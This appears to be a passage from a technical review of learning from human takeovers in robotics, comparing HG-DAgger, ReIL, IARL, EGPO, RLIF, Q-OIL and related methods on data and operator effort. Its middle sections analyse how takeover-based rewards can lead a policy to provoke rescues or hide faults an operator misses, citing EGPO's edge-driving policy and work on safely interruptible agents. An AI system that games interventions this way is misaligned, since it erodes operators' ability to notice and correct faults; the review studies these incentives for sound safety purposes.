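The moment of a takeover may also show what the operator wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shapes into coloured holes. They could grasp and move the arm at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed fixed paths, some of which led to the wrong hole. The data contain 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

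From seven features of the robot's motion, a model estimates the probability that a correction has happened by each time step. The difference between successive estimates gives the probability of a correction at that step. The researchers then combine timing with the first moments of the correction:

P(goal | timing, push) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(push | goal)^0.2

Here "push" means where the person grasps the arm and which way they start to move it. If they take over just as the arm turns away from the red hole, the red hole is more likely to be their intended target.

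Timing and push together identified the goal better than either alone, as long as the data left out corrections from the last tenth of the planned path. When those corrections were included, the combination did worse than the push alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, because they usually let go very near the goal.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use the order of the steps before a correction. The method learns a value V for each step from pairs in which one step is presumably better than the other:

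P(x preferred to y) = Φ((V(x) − V(y)) / 0.1)

If x is worth 0.1 more than y, the probability is again about 84%. Under the "decreasing" hypothesis, each step before the correction is better than the next. Under the "peak-and-drop" hypothesis, the value rises to a peak and then falls until the person steps in. Nobody observes the peak, so training estimates its position along with V. In a further set of pairs, the corrected motion is preferred to the motion the robot had planned, at 30 matching points.

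The test used 876 corrections from the same 120 people. In the trials for choosing a model, the decreasing hypothesis predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for peak-and-drop and 1.18 for the pairs from after the correction. The pairs from after the correction were better at identifying the goal. Combining them with the decreasing hypothesis worked well for both predicting the timing and identifying the goal, and beat a version of MILE adapted to learn values.

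These forecasts are less useful than they sound. Every test rollout contained a correction, so the model was never tested on a robot that needed no help. Neither study used its results to train a robot's policy.

### The same ten seconds under each method

For the 10-second rollout, suppose that expert intervention learning again marks 15 steps as bad. The methods then use the recording as follows:

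| Method | 0–5.5 s | 5.5–7 s | 7–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Ignored | Imitated |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Imitated | Imitated | Imitated, with 2.3 times the weight per step |
| Expert intervention learning | Marked good enough | Marked bad | Imitated |
| MILE | Recorded as "no takeover" | Recorded as "no takeover" | Recorded as "takeover" and imitated |
| Temporal preferences, decreasing | Each step better than the next | Each step better than the next | Better than the robot's planned motion |

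Now suppose the robot started to go wrong at 4.5 seconds and the operator was slow to react. Expert intervention learning marks ten bad steps as good enough, and intervention-weighted regression imitates all 25 bad steps. The only effect on HG-DAgger is that the operator starts from a worse position.

If instead the robot was doing fine and the operator was just being cautious, expert intervention learning marks 15 good steps as bad, while HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression only gain 30 labels they may not have needed. In general, the more a method infers from the timing, the more a badly timed takeover can distort what it learns. The damage may be limited, since Spencer and colleagues report that a poor choice of how many steps to mark as bad gradually reduces performance to about HG-DAgger's level.

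### How people really time their takeovers

Wang and colleagues found that participants often waited to step in until the robot had almost finished. The later study kept only corrections from the first 90% of the path, which left 876 of the original 3,585, although the two counts may treat repeated corrections differently. Waiting made sense in this task because a small push at the end could still put the block in the right hole. It would make less sense with a car heading for a wall, where a late correction might not prevent a crash.

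People can also step in too early. An earlier study by the same group found that participants intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot looked more competent. A fixed error threshold doesn't easily explain this. Korkmaz and Bıyık also mention that an operator may deliberately wait for the robot to fail in a way that is easy to fix. Their formula can't represent this because it depends only on the current state.

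*Q-OIL* tested the assumption more directly. Its eight participants tended to take over when progress stalled, whereas the value of the robot's current action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same whether or not they took over. The paper therefore proposes a rule based on the last k steps:

P(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

V(s) is the estimated value of a state, δ is the least progress the operator will tolerate, and α and β are takeover rates taken from the human data. On data held out from fitting, the rules performed as follows:

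| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Progress is the better predictor, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. The result may also partly reflect the study's procedure, in which participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the instruction would help explain the result.

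The choice of takeover rule affects which learning method looks best. *Q-OIL* ranked six methods by their results with four human operators, then repeated the comparison with simulated operators. The progress rule reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the rule based on poor actions favoured HG-DAgger. Simulated comparisons that time takeovers by the quality of the current action, as MILE's did, may therefore not predict how methods rank with human operators.

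Direct measurements of how timing affects learning come mostly from experiments in which a program plays the human expert. Spencer and colleagues varied the threshold at which a simulated driver took over, and found that a moderate one worked best. A strict threshold used more expert steps and kept the car from making mistakes it could learn from. With a lenient threshold, the driver rarely took over, so the car received little correction.

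Consistency in when the expert takes over may matter as much as the threshold. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained policies for a racing game with a neural network as the expert. The network often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it took over in some and not in others. Expert intervention learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving. The researchers suggest that a novice operator might affect learning in the same way. However, they didn't test a consistent expert on the same game, and the network's actions may have been poor as well as its timing. Shifting the start of recorded human takeovers by known amounts would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the actions.

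## Using takeovers as reward, and the incentives this creates

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that lead to a high total reward over the rest of the run.

Some takeover methods add reinforcement learning because imitation has two weaknesses. HG-DAgger stops learning when the takeovers stop, even if the policy is still slow or clumsy, and it teaches the policy to recover from mistakes rather than avoid them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitates this driver learns to brake at the last moment instead of keeping a safe distance.

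### How ReIL scores a takeover

ReIL comes from the paper that called takeovers more convenient than DAgger and DART. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow it. The value stops at a takeover:

Q(s_t, a_t) = expected value of R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + … + γ^(K−t) R_K

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. K is the last step before the operator takes over, or the last step of the task if nobody does. Whatever the operator achieves after taking over adds nothing to the value of the robot's earlier actions.

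If a takeover follows step K, a constant r_int replaces the task's own reward at that step. Parnichkun and colleagues require that

r_int < R_min / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward the task can give. The right-hand side is the value of receiving R_min for ever, so an action that triggers an immediate takeover is worth less than any alternative.

Their navigation robot used γ = 0.95 and received a reward of 1 per step. Running on for ever is therefore worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Finishing the task gives a final reward of 40, and a takeover gives 0. With n steps still to go, the values are

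- reaching the goal: 20 + 20 × 0.95^n
- a takeover: 20 − 20 × 0.95^n

The robot made two decisions per second, so n = 10 is five seconds away. At that distance, reaching the goal is worth 32.0 and a takeover is worth 8.0. Reaching the goal is always worth more than continuing to run, which is always worth more than a takeover.

With other rewards, the inequality may not be enough. Suppose the reward is the robot's speed, between 0 and 1, and a takeover gives −1. Driving at full speed is worth 8.0 − 0.6 = 7.4 if it makes a takeover unavoidable after ten steps, while driving safely at a fifth of that speed forever is worth 4. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the best policy never triggers a takeover if takeovers end the run with a penalty and some action is always allowed. The second condition may not hold for a car that is going too fast to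 stop.

ReIL also keeps imitation. The policy maximises the sum, over recorded steps, of

α × Q(s, π(s)) − w × ‖π(s) − a‖²

The first term favours actions with high critic values, and the second keeps the policy close to the operator's actions and, more loosely, to the robot's. The weight w is 1 for the operator's steps and a smaller value β for the robot's. In the navigation tasks, α was 0.2 and β was 0.1.

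### Where the reward helped

In the simulated pole-balancing task, a program took over whenever the cart or the pole left a set range. A run succeeded once the policy had balanced the pole for 3,000 steps in a row.

| Method | Supervised steps in successful runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 251.6 | 20 of 20 |
| ReIL | 270.7 | 20 of 20 |
| IARL, simplified | 411.3 | 16 of 20 |
| ReIL without imitation | 978.7 | 3 of 4 |

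The gap between ReIL and HG-DAgger is small compared with the variation between runs, so the reward brought no visible benefit here. Removing imitation made the results much worse.

The results were different on the wheeled robot, which had a human operator. Parnichkun and colleagues trained both methods offline on the same recordings for obstacle avoidance. In episodes of about 36 steps, the ReIL policy needed 0.27 supervised steps per episode, compared with 1.00 for the HG-DAgger policy. HG-DAgger's turning speed also changed almost three times as much from one step to the next.

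During online training, HG-DAgger's path oscillated more and more as the corrections accumulated. This resembles the weaving of the one-tenth-scale car, which had also learned mostly from recoveries. When the policy also imitated the robot's own steps, but without a critic, the episodes grew longer over time, probably because the policy was copying its own inefficient driving.

The evidence for ReIL is still thin. Each online experiment consisted of one or two runs of 100 episodes. On a second task, driving into a target, neither offline policy needed any takeovers.

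### Two bad incentives

Suppose ReIL's values included rewards earned after a takeover. A slow policy that needs 40 more steps to reach the goal would have a value of 20 + 20 × 0.95^40, or about 22.6. If it steered at an obstacle instead, and the operator took over and reached the goal in 10 steps, the value would be about 32.0. Training would then favour steering at the obstacle. This could happen even if the policy had no representation of the operator, because the critic would credit the robot's action with what the operator did next.

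Stopping the value at the takeover solves that problem, but training still favours policies that avoid takeovers. Avoiding takeovers is the same as behaving well only if the operator notices every fault. Suppose a short cut reaches the goal in 10 steps but scrapes the furniture, while the clean route takes 40. If the operator notices a fraction p of the scrapes and takes over at once, the short cut is worth (1 − p) × 32.0. This exceeds the clean route's value of 22.6 whenever p is below about 0.29, so an operator who misses three scrapes in four would train the robot to keep scraping the furniture.

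HG-DAgger ignores the robot's own steps, so it has neither incentive, but it also can't learn that the short cut was bad.

### Ending the run, or charging for the takeover

ReIL took the idea of stopping at a takeover from *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018). The reward was the car's forward speed, and each run ended when the safety driver took control, so the value of a state was roughly the distance the car would cover before a takeover. In the best result, which used a compressed version of the camera image, a small electric car learned to follow a 250-metre private road after 11 training runs, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres. It started without demonstrations, though the team had tuned the algorithm in simulation. With raw images, the car needed 35 runs and the driver still had to take over once in the test.

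Kendall and colleagues point out that a car trained this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain. The reward also becomes less informative as the car improves, because takeovers become rare. This problem is milder than in HG-DAgger because the distance covered still gives some feedback.

Another approach, IARL, lets the run continue but subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every step under the operator's control. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*. In their drone simulation, hovering earned 5 per step, flying towards the goal at the ideal speed earned 7, and the penalty was 5.

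A fixed penalty can be too low. With IARL's discount factor of 0.96, hovering in a dead end forever is worth 5 / 0.04 = 125. A takeover of n steps at the ideal speed, followed by a long clear flight, is worth 50 + 125 × 0.96^n. This is more than 125 for any takeover of up to 12 steps, so provoking a short rescue would give a higher return than hovering. Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't report that the drone did this.

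In simulation, where the expert was a program, the policy could become dependent on the expert. IARL's reward term doesn't train the policy on steps where the expert is in control, so without imitation the policy never learns what to do there. A version without imitation did acceptably with the expert standing by, but collided in 42% of tests without the expert. Adding imitation of the expert's actions reduced this to 0%. On a real drone with a human operator, takeovers became less frequent, but the team considered unaided tests too dangerous, so these results can't rule out the same dependence.

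Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, let the penalty adjust itself. Their method, EGPO, maximises

total reward − λ × (takeover steps − C)

where C is the number of takeover steps allowed per run. A controller raises λ when there are too many takeovers and lowers it when there are few. In a driving simulator with a program as the expert, the trained policy completed 85% of unaided test drives, about as many as the expert.

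When Peng, Li and colleagues removed the limit, the policy learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. Takeovers became extremely frequent, and unaided success fell to zero. This is consistent with the policy having learned to provoke takeovers, which is how they interpret it.

### Using only the moment of the takeover

RLIF uses no task reward, so the operator's success does not affect the reward. The robot's last step before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. The critic spreads the penalty back over the actions that led to the takeover, so nobody has to choose how many of them to mark as bad, which expert intervention learning requires.

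The operator's actions don't have to be good either, as long as the takeovers come at the right time. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation, with programs as experts. On a walking task, with an expert that scored about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100, RLIF reached 102.9 and HG-DAgger reached 11.9. With an expert that scored about 110, the best version of HG-DAgger slightly outperformed RLIF, 112.7 to 109.0.

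RLIF succeeded with the weak expert mostly because of when the takeovers happened. A separate value function triggered them, and it was much better at rating the robot's actions than the expert was at performing the task. When takeovers came at random, RLIF scored only 19.1. HG-DAgger's takeovers came either at random or when the robot's action differed enough from the expert's, so HG-DAgger never benefited from the value function.

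RLIF has also worked with a person taking over. A robot arm learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance in six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets, and then succeeded every time. It reached 95% success at unfolding a cloth after seven rounds. The person evidently timed the takeovers well enough for the robot to learn both tasks.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

In all these methods, takeovers are meant to change what the policy learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent that. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

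They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether this holds can depend on one detail of how the learner updates its values. Two standard algorithms move Q(s, a) towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually executes next

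Suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot's best action in the next state is worth 10, and the operator forces a stop worth 2. Q-learning's target is 9 and Sarsa's is 1.8. After many such stops, a robot trained with Sarsa learns to avoid that state, while Q-learning's estimate of the state's value stays as high as before. Orseau and Armstrong fix this in Sarsa by computing the target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

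Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of one way of acting while the robot follows another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods, which IARL uses, among the methods that interruptions do affect.

An off-policy algorithm gives the policy no incentive to seek or avoid takeovers only if a takeover changes nothing except the action. ReIL and RLIF both use off-policy algorithms, but ReIL ends the run at a takeover and RLIF penalizes it, so both train the policy to avoid takeovers.

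EGPO's result is harder to explain because it also uses an off-policy algorithm, yet without the limit its policy drove at the edge of the road. One possible reason is that Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which is why they don't allow interruptions to be certain from the start. EGPO's expert reliably blocked actions to which it assigned very low probability, so the learner seldom observed their results. EGPO's critic was also a neural network, whereas the proof for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

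A robot should learn from a takeover that prevented a crash, but not from one where the safety driver was only making way for another car. Kendall and colleagues handled the second kind with an "undo" command, which erased the run and restored the policy to its earlier state. The other methods here treat every takeover as a sign of a fault.

### Has a robot done either?

Provoked takeovers occurred in the EGPO experiment, which was run in simulation. ReIL, IARL, RLIF and *Learning to Drive in a Day* report no provoked or evaded takeovers in their tests on physical robots. None of these tests was designed to look for such behaviour, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

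Provoked takeovers would be easy to notice because they would keep the operator busy. It is harder to detect a robot that evades takeovers by hiding its faults, because takeovers would also fall if the robot stopped making faults. In software, a reinforcement learner has found actions that fooled a learned filter meant to block them. A test for evasion on a robot would need a second source of information, such as a contact sensor or a reviewer who watches the recordings, to count the faults that the operator missed.

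The IARL simulation could have included such a check. Its simulated expert prevented about 95% of collisions, and the simulator recorded the rest, but the team discarded those runs so that the policy would learn only from takeovers. Comparing how often the expert failed to prevent a collision early and late in training would have shown whether the policy was drifting towards faults that the expert didn't catch.

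### Rewarding the correction

Recent methods also give the operator's actions a positive value. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without a task reward. During a takeover, their critic learns a value of +1 for the operator's action and −1 for the action the robot would have taken. These "proxy values" stand in for a reward, and ordinary value updates spread them to other steps. The policy also imitates the operator directly.

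The tasks were to move forward without hitting anything, using colour and depth images, and to follow a person at a distance. Training from scratch took at most 15 minutes, or about 4,500 decisions at five per second.

The formula may reintroduce the first bad incentive. If the best action in a state is worth +1 because the operator once demonstrated it there, the robot action that led to that state gets a value of about γ, even if that action was the mistake that made the takeover necessary. The imitation term may limit this effect, but it doesn't remove it from the critic.

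*Q-OIL* addresses this directly. It adds a bonus b to every step under the operator's control, which encourages the policy to explore what the operator did without treating it as correct. To keep the bonus away from earlier steps, it trains two critics with these targets:

- task critic: r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy uses the optimistic critic, but both critics' targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus.

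With a single critic, a bonus of b = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a ten-step takeover would add about 0.76 to the value of the robot's action just before it, compared with a reward of 1 for completing a task. With two critics, the takeover would add nothing to that value. In a 20 × 20 grid with a program as the expert, the single critic spread the bonus over all the visited squares, and the policy got stuck before reaching the goal. In simulated manipulation, the single-critic version performed worse as the bonus grew, while the two-critic version stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

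The *Q-OIL* comparison included HIL-SERL (2025), which trains on the robot's and the operator's actions together, using a task reward. When four people supervised simulated robots, neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned the tasks within the budget of 8,000 or 12,000 steps, while *Q-OIL* reached a high success rate. HIL-SERL may need more steps. RLIF had succeeded on the real peg, and its failure here may be due to when people take over. If they wait until progress has stalled, the penalty falls on a step that may be no worse than the ones before it.

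On a real single-arm robot with one operator, *Q-OIL* had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The comparison method in this test combined imitation of the operator with reinforcement learning but had no bonus.

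| Two-armed task | Success without bonus | Success with *Q-OIL* | Steps under human control, without bonus | Steps under human control, with *Q-OIL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle result comes from 30 test runs per method, and a gap of 15 successes to none is unlikely to be luck in testing. The coffee result, seven successes against three in ten runs each, could easily be chance. The bottle figures seem to come from a single training run per method, so they don't measure how much the outcome would vary if the same operator trained the robot again.

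## How much data each method needs

Suppose a robot takes 60 seconds to do a task, recorded at ten steps per second. In the simplest form of DAgger, the operator labels all 600 steps of a run. In DART, the operator drives the whole time and also produces 600 labels. With takeovers, an operator who steps in twice, for five seconds each time, produces 100 labels.

Labelling the DAgger run from a half-speed video, as the Berkeley students did, takes 120 seconds. The DART run takes 60 seconds of driving. The takeover run also takes 60 seconds, because the operator has to watch the policy during the 50 seconds it is in control.

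| Unit | DAgger, half-speed video | DART | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from one run | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| Operator time for one run | 120 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Supervised steps | 0 | 600 | 100 |
| Changes of control | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot time | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Operator time for 600 labels | 2 min | 1 min | 6 min |

A takeover run seems to require the fewest labels, but the operator would need six such runs to produce 600 labels. DAgger appears to require no supervised steps, although it takes the most operator time per run. DAgger takes 180 seconds if someone also has to stand by while the policy drives, as the drone pilot did.

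For takeovers to use operator time as efficiently as the other methods, each takeover label has to improve the policy as much as three video labels or six DART labels. That may well happen, since takeovers occur mostly in states where the policy fails. The example also assumes rather few takeovers. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's block-fitting experiment, the human supervisors took over 30–40% of the time. At that rate, a run would yield 180 to 240 takeover labels, and each would only have to match about one and a half video labels or three DART labels.

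The time it takes to change control can alter the ranking again. Under the burden formula from *LazyDAgger*, the DART run has a burden of 600 and the takeover run has a burden of 4L + 100, where L is the number of steps one change of control takes. The takeover run has the lower burden if L is below 125 steps, or 12.5 seconds. An operator who is already holding the controls needs much less time than that.

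Equal label counts therefore don't mean equal human time. Kelly and colleagues report better sample efficiency per label in their driving study, but the takeovers may have used more of the driver's time. The theoretical results also depend on whether data is counted in demonstrations or labels. Foster and colleagues found no general advantage for interaction per demonstration, while Li and Zhang found an advantage per label.

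"Human time" can include or exclude time spent watching the robots. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a study of robot-gated takeovers, ten people also used HG-DAgger to supervise three simulated robots at once. Human time was about two-thirds of the total time. Participants had to monitor all the robots, so this figure presumably excludes some of the time they spent watching. The gap may also reflect the extra time the simulator needed to produce the video.

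### No experiment with all three methods

There appears to be no published experiment in which the same people use DAgger, DART and takeovers on the same task. The closest recent study compares two kinds of takeover. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, had 14 novices correct a robot arm with HG-DAgger and with a version in which the robot executes a mixture during the takeover:

action = (1 − α) × operator's action + α × policy's action

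α, which ranges from 0 to 1, falls when the operator's command points in a different direction from the policy's, when the situation is unfamiliar to the policy, or when the operator pushes the controls hard. The policy then trains on the blended action.

Two of the researchers also collected data, with five rounds of 15 runs per method on each of two real tasks. Policies trained on their blended takeovers succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than those trained on their ordinary takeovers. With the novices' data, blending did better in three of four conditions, but both methods improved the policy less than they had with the researchers' data. Novices' corrections may be less useful, but the controller may also have contributed, since the novices used a SpaceMouse and the researchers used a virtual-reality handset.

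Older experiments connect DAgger, DART and takeovers through pairwise comparisons. With human operators, ordinary demonstrations beat labels given on video, DART beat ordinary demonstrations, and takeovers beat DAgger with random switching. With a program as the expert, DART matched DAgger. In that test, Laskey and colleagues ran both methods for the same number of rounds, tried several values of DAgger's mixing probability β, and chose 0.5. Under DAgger, the expert therefore shared control at random throughout, which suits a program better than a person.

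These results suggest that people teach better with DART or with takeovers than with the versions of DAgger they tried. The results don't show whether DART needs less data than takeovers, because the experiments comparing each method with DAgger used different kinds of DAgger and different kinds of expert.

### Adding noise to recorded takeovers

Takeovers and DART can also work together. In Policy-Calibrated DAgger, Wang and Kantor add DART-style noise to takeovers after recording them, so the expert never has to fight it. Their policy is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and removes noise from them step by step until they form an action chunk. Each round works as follows:

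1. The expert takes over during runs of the policy, as in HG-DAgger.
2. At the recorded states, the computer compares the policy's action chunk with what the expert did next. This gives the error covariance Σ̂, and so the shape of the noise.
3. The computer runs simulations to estimate how large the noise should be.
4. It shifts the recorded robot positions by random amounts of that size, and labels each shifted position with a smooth movement back to the recorded path.
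5. The policy trains on the demonstrations, the takeovers and the shifted copies.

The simulations in step 3 replace DART's guess α. Wang and Kantor add some noise to the expert's recorded chunk and let the policy remove the noise. The result stays close to the expert's movement when they add a little noise, and comes closer to what the policy would have done by itself when they add more. Letting the policy run alone and measuring how far it ends up from the expert would be simpler, but it would count a different and equally good route as an error, as DART's own error estimate does.

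They model the expert and the policy as two springs, one pulling the robot towards the recorded path and the other pulling it away. If s is the share of noise, from 0 to 1, the robot settles at a distance from the path of

x = W × s / (s + k × (1 − s))

where W is the distance at which the policy would settle alone, and k is the strength of the expert's pull relative to the policy's. Measuring x at up to 13 noise levels makes it possible to fit W and k. If k = 3 and the robot settles 1 cm from the path at s = 0.5, for instance, then W is 4 cm. The method sets α to T × ‖W‖², so DART's formula gives noise with covariance ‖W‖² / tr(Σ̂) × Σ̂.

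The expert in the experiments was a program, a path planner with full knowledge of the simulated scene. It took over when the policy was about to collide or had stalled, and it handed back control after completing part of its planned path. In the simpler task, a flat arm with three links had to reach a target among obstacles. A policy cloned from 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of takeovers gave these results, averaged over five repetitions of the whole process:

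| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers alone (HG-DAgger) | 79.9% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Takeovers with calibrated noise | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

The noise raised the success rate by a modest 2.8 points on average. The saving in data was more useful, since two rounds of takeovers with noise gave a better policy than four rounds without it.

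The calibrated noise did about as well as the best of five fixed noise sizes, which the researchers could identify only by trying all five. The best size also got smaller as the policy improved, and by the fifth round the two largest sizes gave worse results than no noise.

The cloned policy got no extra demonstrations to match the takeover data, so some of the rise from 68.0% to 79.9% may come from having more data of any kind, rather than from the takeovers themselves.

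In the second task, a simulated six-joint arm had to use camera images to reach an engine lever through a narrow, cluttered space. Behaviour cloning succeeded 58.0% of the time. Takeovers alone did not improve the success rate, which was 57.4% after one round and 58.1% after two.

Wang and Kantor attribute this to the timing of the failures. Most were collisions in the first second of a run, which left little time for a person to take over and record a correction. Corrections from later in other runs couldn't help much either, because a policy that crashes in the first second never reaches those states.

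With calibrated noise, success was 68.8% after the first round and 63.4% after the second. These gains are uncertain because they come from three repetitions, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points for each method. The noisy examples were also approximate, since the computer shifted the recorded joint positions but reused the original camera image.

### Corrections or more demonstrations

A team that already has a working policy can use its remaining budget to collect either corrections or more ordinary demonstrations. Several studies compare the two at an equal budget, though they define the budget differently.

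*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. Four people trained a simulated drone to land on a small pad, using demonstrations only, takeovers only, or half of each, with the same number of episodes for each method. After 20 episodes, the drone landed successfully in 90% of attempts when trained on the mixture and 76% when trained on demonstrations alone. The mixture also used about 38% fewer recorded human actions, because the operators controlled the drone for only part of each takeover episode.

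Takeovers alone did worst. They started from a randomly initialised policy, which flew so erratically that it was slow to learn a stable landing from the operators' corrections. This agrees with Li and Zhang's later theory, in which initial demonstrations make the requested labels far more useful. Later experiments with robot arms also start from demonstrations, and most have found the same advantage for corrections.

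*DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on a simulated humanoid robot. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning, with access to the exact positions of objects. The first policy learned from 200 successful demonstrations by the expert. Whenever the policy failed, the expert restarted from a randomly chosen moment of the failed run and tried to finish the task. Park and colleagues call this DAgger, but in this report's terms it is a takeover with a rewind.

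Three rounds added 200 successful corrections each. The control policy instead learned from 800 ordinary demonstrations, so the number of successful trajectories was equal. Each policy had 100 test runs per task:

| Task | 200 demonstrations | 800 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations and 600 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Open a drawer | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| Press a button | 59% | 57% | 69% |
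| Walk, then pick up an object | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Quadrupling the demonstrations made almost no difference. The corrections made picking possible, an improvement far too large to be explained by chance in the tests. The six-point gain on the drawer could be due to chance. The benefit also took time to appear. After one round, the success rate was only 17% for picking and 1% for walking and picking.

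Counting trajectories slightly overstates how much labelled data the corrections needed, because a correction starts partway through the task and usually contains fewer labels than a demonstration. But it also leaves out some of the work, since each correction requires a failed run by the policy, and the expert's unsuccessful attempts don't count towards the 600. This hardly matters when the expert is a program working in a simulator, but a human expert would spend time on every failed attempt.

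*RaC* (Hu and colleagues) compared methods using human operators and equal numbers of recorded human time steps. In its takeovers, the operator backs the robot out before correcting it. The team had the resources to scale up ordinary demonstrations on only one real task, hanging a shirt on a hanger with two arms. On that task, RaC needed at most half as much human data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance. Takeovers in the style of HG-DAgger fell between the two.

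The paper's claim of a tenfold saving in data rests on comparisons with other laboratories' results. Its policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of tests after five hours of data, while an earlier system had reached 75.0% after about 89 hours. The two projects used different robots and policies, so the difference can't be due only to how people gave the corrections. The twofold figure is a better estimate of that effect, though it comes from a single task. The count of data hours also leaves out runs in which the policy succeeded alone, even though these were added to the training data and an operator had to watch them.

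Hu and colleagues attribute the saving in data to retrying. Suppose each attempt to put the collar on the hanger succeeds half the time, and the policy can always back out after a failure. With three attempts it succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, even though it is no better at the difficult step. Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to back out: in a sample from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, only 3.7% of episodes contained such a recovery. As the trained policies' success rates rose, they made more recoveries per successful run, as this explanation predicts.

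The dexterous-hand study by Zhu and colleagues shows most clearly what equal counts can hide. Corrections by its human operators beat an equal number of demonstrations, with equal training and 20 test runs per policy. But Zhu and colleagues also estimated the labour, including resets and watching:

| What the operators collected | Worker-hours per 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.0 |
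| Corrections | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning runs | 1.2 |

A correction therefore took nearly twice as much worker time as a demonstration. Collecting the 200 demonstrations and 100 corrections used to train the policies took about 7.9 worker-hours, enough time to collect about 395 demonstrations. A comparison at equal labour would use roughly 400 demonstrations, but the researchers base their conclusion about corrections on totals of 250 and 300 episodes. Corrections may still give better results at equal labour, but by a smaller margin.

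Reinforcement learning improved the policy with the least human work. The operator reset the scene, watched, and marked each run as a success or a failure. On passing a marker between hands, 150 such runs raised success from 70% to 100%, for a total of 9.7 worker-hours. The same number of worker-hours of demonstrations and corrections gave about 75%. Reinforcement learning worked here only because the policy was already fairly good, and it brought little improvement when a policy succeeded less than about 20% of the time.

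### Turning ten corrections into a thousand

If corrections are expensive, a simulator may be able to multiply them. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, did this for robots that are wrong about where an object is. In one task the robot had to fit a nut over a peg, but its reading of the peg's position was off by up to 4 cm in each direction. The human operator could see the true position, and took over ten times to show the robot how to recover after missing. The computer then generated 1,000 further corrections:

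1. It placed the peg somewhere new and gave the robot a new wrong reading of its position.
2. It let the policy run until the robot touched something in the wrong place.
3. It chose one of the ten human recoveries at random and moved it to the new scene, so that the gripper followed the same path relative to the true peg position.
4. It steered the gripper to the start of that path and replayed the movement.
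5. If the robot completed the task, the recovery went into the training data.

The starting policy had learned from 1,000 demonstrations, which a similar program had generated from ten human ones. These are the success rates over 50 test runs after further training:

| Added data | Nut on peg | Two-piece assembly | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human takeovers | 40% | 6% | 10% |
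| 1,000 generated demonstrations | 64% | 16% | 18% |
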